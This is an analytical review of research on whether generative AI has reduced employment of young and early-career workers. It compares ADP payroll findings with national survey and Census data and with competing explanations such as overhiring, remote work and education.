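Technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic and then stopped. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and fell sharply, which Frank and colleagues consider consistent with the correction of a hiring bubble. They also mention a change to Section 174 of the US tax code. Before 2022, a firm could deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, in the year it paid them. From the 2022 tax year, it had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, so it could owe tax on money it had already paid out in wages. Frank and colleagues offer the tax explanation only as a hypothesis, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on employment.

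The gap remains large when the tech industry is removed from the data, although under both explanations it should shrink a lot. In the sample of firms that ADP observed continuously from 2021, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is 19.3 points. It is 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. The industry also employs only about 10% of young graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which is too few to account for their troubles as a whole.

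Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the two exclusions separately, so neither run removes both the developers at banks and the marketing staff at software companies. Even so, tech overhiring and Section 174 seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, however much they contributed to the fall among developers. Banks, consultancies and other employers of office workers might also have overhired, and dropping tech firms doesn't test that.

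### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues argue more broadly that ChatGPT's release is a bad dividing line. In their records, which run from 2015 to October 2025, the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations started rising in early 2022 and leveled off after the release. If AI were the cause, the risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

Unemployment records mostly miss new graduates, so the researchers used more than ten million LinkedIn profiles to study them. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Recent classes were also underrepresented in better-paid jobs, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to jobs exposed to AI.

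The ADP data also contain an early decline. Using firms with records back to 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed quintiles of jobs. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office workers came through the lockdowns better. They have since lost about 30 points. The researchers count 13 of those points as a reversal of the pandemic gain and the other 17 as a fall below the pre-pandemic relative level.

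The relative position of exposed jobs had returned to its old level by about November 2022. If the decline had been only a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole gap is an after-effect of the pandemic, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. The relative position fell 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or about 0.4 a month. On these rounded figures, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. The case for a new cause depends on the decline continuing past the old baseline, and two years of data are fairly little to establish what was normal.

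The two papers differ on what happened next, with unemployment risk leveling off in one and the employment gap widening in the other. Both could be right, because someone who never gets a first job doesn't usually claim unemployment insurance. A decline in employment caused by reduced hiring would therefore barely appear in Frank and colleagues' records.

### Remote work

The pandemic also made many office jobs remote. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that this made junior staff a worse investment. A firm hires a beginner partly for the work they do now, minus the time senior staff spend supervising them, and partly for the experienced worker they may become. Remote work makes supervision take longer and slows learning, so it reduces both benefits.

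The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because mostly the same occupations are exposed to both. The rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rank occupations identically. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires from online résumés and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either kind of exposure predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they put both into one regression, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

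Lambert and Schindler also looked at whether employers had advertised remote or hybrid work, instead of relying on exposure scores. Employers that had done so in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than other employers with a similar mix of occupations. They don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment, since they study only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

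Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran Lambert and Schindler's specification on the ADP data and got the opposite result. With exposure to AI and to remote work both included, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure predicts a junior share of hires 1.5 points lower in 2025, relative to 2019. The estimate for remote work turns slightly positive. The outcomes aren't quite the same, because Lambert and Schindler define juniors by the seniority of the position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to use age.

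Neither result is conclusive, because when two variables overlap this much, modest differences in the data can change which one appears to explain the decline. Another problem with the ADP estimates is that they show a significantly negative AI effect in 2018, relative to 2019, before ChatGPT or the pandemic could have mattered. Jobs that people can't do from home provide better evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. Among these jobs, young workers' employment grew more slowly in those fairly exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, than in less-exposed ones. Remote work could still explain part of the decline in other jobs.

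### Education

Education makes more difference than any other control that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried. They measured it as the share of workers in each occupation who had a college degree in 2017. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points. The researchers prefer the sample that starts in 2018 because it shows earlier trends.

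| Control | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| College share | −9.1 (significant only at the 10% level) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Controlling for college share cuts the gap by about half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. With all three controls, the estimate in the preferred sample has a margin of error of about 11 points. That range includes both no gap and a gap as large as the one without controls.

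If education is a confounder, the smaller estimate, which controls for it, is the better one. It may be a confounder because the pandemic disrupted schooling. If recent graduates are less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so without the control this drop in hiring would look like an effect of AI.

Education may also be part of how AI affects jobs. If AI competes with codified knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, it would hurt graduate occupations because they rely on what colleges teach. Comparing only occupations with similar college shares would then remove part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate would be closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. That range is hard to narrow with the available data because no occupation in the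 least exposed quintile has a college share above 35%.

Splitting the occupations by education provides evidence for both sides. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined overall and AI exposure makes little difference. Frank and colleagues think a weak market for graduates would produce this pattern. But a weak graduate market can't easily explain the results for occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. There, employment has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed, and the divergence extends to workers up to age 30.

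Frank and colleagues also offer some evidence against the idea that AI has devalued what graduates know. They used three million course syllabi to estimate how much each graduate's program covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose programs covered more of these tasks found their first jobs slightly faster than others, and earned slightly more if they entered occupations highly exposed to AI. However, the syllabi stop in 2017, and students who chose those programs may have done better anyway.

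Differences in education between occupations would less easily explain the finding that young workers lost ground mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. But the main regression behind that finding doesn't control for the share of workers in each occupation who are college graduates. Adding that control would show whether using AI for automation still predicts the decline among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

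## Whether national data show the same gap

National statistics can show whether the gap in the ADP sample also exists at other employers. Controls for education or remote work can't show this, though they can suggest what explains the gap within the sample. But most of the early studies that used national statistics looked at the job market as a whole rather than at young workers.

### The job market as a whole

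The best known of these studies came out in October 2025 from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee wrote it, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). They used the CPS to track the occupational mix, each occupation's share of all workers. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the shares of the most exposed occupations should fall, and the mix should change unusually fast.

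Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* compares how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how it changed over similar periods after computers and the internet were introduced. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed about the same, and unemployed people did not become more likely to come from exposed jobs. The historical comparison is a fairly weak test because, as the researchers point out, computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces.

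They also compared exposure scores with records of how people use Claude and found little relationship. This somewhat weakens their null result, because if exposure scores don't reliably show where people use AI, a real effect could be hard to see in data sorted by those scores.

The Budget Lab has kept updating the analysis. In its October 14, 2026 update, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

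None of this contradicts the Canaries paper, because the group whose employment fell is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. An 11% fall among that 57% removes at most about 0.6% of total employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), in a sample that grew by about 6% over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no economy-wide displacement, and even in the most exposed quintile, employment across all ages grew by about 4%.

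The occupational mix also can't reveal a shift from younger to older workers within an occupation. If companies replace some 23-year-old developers with the same number of 40-year-olds, developers' share of all workers stays the same. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method could miss harm to small groups. They say their results are consistent with AI adding to unemployment among early-career workers, and also with a weak job market doing so.

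The CPS shows a weak version of the Canaries pattern. Atkinson and Yamco, in the Dallas Fed article *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, used twelve-month averages to smooth the monthly figures for workers aged 20 to 24. The share employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. If all of that decline had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point.

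### The payroll sample and the American Community Survey

The disagreement over young workers is harder to resolve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP sample with the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly government household survey large enough to divide young workers by occupation. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the ACS it grew 2.2 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

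The ACS result is therefore compatible with no gap and, if the survey's counts are right, rules out a national gap as large as the one in the ADP sample. Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's coverage, changes the figure only to 1.9 points, so part-time and self-employed workers don't account for the difference between the two datasets.

The researchers' breakdown by sector is more informative than the overall comparison. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the most exposed jobs grew less than the least exposed.

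| Sector | Share of young workers: ADP / ACS | Gap in ADP | Gap in ACS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% / 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Goods-producing | 23% / 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18% / 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% / 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |
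| Leisure and other services | 10% / 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) |

In professional, information and financial services, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 6% in the ADP sample and 8% in the ACS, while their employment in the least exposed jobs grew in both. The ACS confidence interval is wide but comfortably excludes zero. The ACS covers people at every kind of employer, so this is good evidence that the decline in that sector isn't limited to ADP's clients.

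The ADP sample and the ACS differ most in education, health and public administration, mainly because of jobs with little exposure to AI. Employment of young workers in those jobs rose by 15% in the ADP sample and fell by 12% in the ACS. In the most exposed jobs, employment of young workers rose in both.

ADP's sample leans toward the sector with the widest gap, but that probably explains only a little of the discrepancy. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the survey's sector shares instead of ADP's own moves the result from about −13 to about −11. This calculation is rough because exposed and less-exposed jobs are spread differently across sectors, but it leaves most of the difference unexplained.

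Part of the rest may come from how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Each respondent stands for a certain number of people, and the bureau sets these weights so that the totals match its population estimates. For 2024 it substantially revised those estimates, using a better method for counting net international migration. The revision had the greatest effect on people who aren't householders, such as young adults living with their parents. Non-householders make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed. So the average weight fell more for workers in the least exposed jobs, which would make growth in those jobs look too low and the exposure gap too small.

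The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages or averages across these years instead of totals, but the Canaries paper measures changes in total employment. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weighting them. This raised the gap among full-time employees from 1.9 points to 4.2 and roughly halved the odd result in education, health and public administration. But unweighted counts do not represent the population, and even if accepted, they remove only about a fifth of the difference between the two sources.

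Some of the jobs may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample. If the established firms in the sample stopped hiring junior analysts and newer or smaller firms hired them instead, the sample would show a decline that did not happen nationally. Applications to start businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level, so there were new firms that could have hired them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but the firms this adds are also ADP clients. They call this kind of reallocation a particular concern and warn against assuming that the gap is the same size in the whole economy.

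Reallocation is a less convincing explanation for professional, information and financial services. If junior jobs there had moved to smaller firms in the same sector, they would still appear in the ACS. They could instead have moved to a different sector. A graduate who would once have joined a bank may now do office work for a hospital. The ACS does show a 13% rise in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs in education, health and public administration, but it doesn't follow people from one job to another, so it can't confirm such a shift.

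All of these figures stop at 2024. The gap in the ADP sample had reached about 20.5 points by mid-2026, but the comparison with the ACS can't show how much the gap widened outside that sample after 2024.

### Hiring records and college majors

Two Census Bureau working papers avoid some of these limits by using administrative records, which don't depend on who uses ADP or answers a survey. Tucker's paper studies early-career hiring, and *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) examines graduates by college major. Two other studies use the CPS to examine whether young people are working at all: *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) and *AI and Young-adult Jobs* (Ozimek and Goldschlag, 2026, for the Economic Innovation Group).

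| Study | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | Workers aged 22 to 24 in industries with more and less AI exposure, state by state | Employment down 12% in the most exposed fifth over ten quarters, stable in less-exposed industries |
| Orr and colleagues | New graduates of majors with more and less AI exposure | Initial employment down 5 points and earnings down 13% for the most exposed |
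| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026, against earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Ozimek and Goldschlag | People aged 22 to 25 with and without degrees | Share with a job down in both groups, slightly more among those without degrees |

Tucker's result is the best evidence from outside ADP that employment fell among young workers in exposed parts of the economy. The decline appears in most sectors, although a few dominate the most exposed group. It came mainly from a drop in hiring, as in the ADP sample. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk, so fewer hires made up a normal share of it.

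The study can't show how large the gap between occupations is, because it sorts people by industry. A receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed, while a programmer at a hospital might not. Its 12% figure therefore measures something different from the 19% in the Canaries paper.

The timing also complicates the AI explanation. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many employers could have put it to serious use, and some of Tucker's estimates show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic. But Tucker also found that the hiring of young people to replace departing workers fell abruptly compared with that of older people in the same industries. The argument that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group applies less here, because it concerns the number of people employed and Tucker compares hires.

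Orr, Tucker and Warren measured graduates' exposure to AI by their major. They used the ACS to see which occupations each major's recent graduates had entered before ChatGPT, then averaged those occupations' exposure scores. A computer science graduate who never finds a programming job therefore still counts as exposed, whereas payroll records would show that person in whatever job they took, or not at all. The researchers then followed employment and earnings at fixed times after graduation.

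The Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* attributes part of the 13% fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This could help explain why pay looks stable in the ADP sample. A graduate who takes a clerical job at a charity instead of an analyst's job at a bank earns less, even if neither employer has changed what it pays. The shift also fits the idea that some young workers moved to other employers, though for lower pay.

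Majors differ in more than their exposure to AI, and graduates in majors that lead to technology jobs would have suffered from that industry's hiring slump anyway. The result also seems to conflict with the syllabus study by Frank and colleagues, in which graduates who had learned more AI-exposed skills did slightly better. The two Census papers share an author and take much the same approach to exposure, so they aren't entirely independent evidence.

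### Unemployment and people who have stopped looking

Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu tested whether it jumped that summer, when they expected AI use at work to have become common enough to affect a graduating class. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree but no higher degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

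Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Official unemployment excludes anyone who hasn't searched for work in the past four weeks, so they added people who wanted a job but weren't looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work.

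This is a useful check on predictions of a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but it is weaker evidence against the Canaries finding, which concerns a decline that began several years earlier. If AI had already reduced graduate hiring in 2024 and 2025, the baseline would include that reduction. A graduate who trained as an accountant but works in a restaurant also counts as employed. And the CPS sample is small enough that a modest increase could go undetected.

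Ozimek and Goldschlag argue that graduates have not fared worse than other young people, although the unemployment rate makes it appear that they have. Over the year before they wrote, young adults without degrees had been more likely to give up looking for work, and people who stop looking are not counted as unemployed. The share of all 22-to-25-year-olds who have a job does account for them, and it fell both for graduates and for those without degrees. Excluding students makes the results for people without degrees slightly worse. The Economic Policy Institute also found that unemployment rose in both groups and took this as a sign that AI is unlikely to be the cause.

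AI could replace some jobs that don't require a degree, but Ozimek and Goldschlag doubt that there are enough of them to matter. Customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed people aged 22 to 25 between 2018 and 2021, and data entry workers made up 0.2%. But their argument is only loosely relevant to the gap between exposed and less-exposed jobs, because having a degree is a rough proxy for exposure to AI.

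Studies that sort unemployed people by exposure have reached conflicting results. The CPS analysis by the Economic Innovation Group (2025) found that unemployment had risen less in the most exposed occupations than elsewhere, and that workers in those occupations were the least likely to leave the labor force. But Kaymak (2026) at the Cleveland Fed found, in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people there were taking longer to find new jobs. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found a larger decline in job-finding among highly exposed workers. Across the labor force, however, the decline was largest among people with stable work histories, most of whom are not the newcomers the Canaries paper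 focuses on.

Atkinson and Yamco explain that such studies are a poor test for new graduates because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has only worked in a café is counted as an unemployed café worker. They instead measured the share of people entering the labor force who found work in their first month. For young people entering the most exposed occupations, that share had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while it held steady for those entering the least exposed. They found no similar pattern in layoffs.

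### Evidence from abroad and the case for waiting

The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 Head Topics report.

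The economist Jed Kolko thinks claims of harm to particular groups are premature. In *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (2026), a review for Brookings, he argues that exposure scores often disagree with one another and with data on actual use, so results can depend on which score a researcher picks. Besides overhiring and remote work, he lists tariffs and reliance on immigrants as ways exposed jobs may differ from others. Most earlier technologies also took years to show up in economic data.

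The first objection has less force against the Canaries paper than against much of the field. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, and young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13% under each. The second objection is harder to answer because their main controls don't include tariffs or immigration. Immigration could matter a good deal, since nearly half of the shortfall, measured against keeping pace with less-exposed jobs, comes from growth in those jobs. Kolko's caution therefore applies more to the cause of the decline than to its existence, at least in professional, information and financial services, where the payroll records and the ACS both show it.
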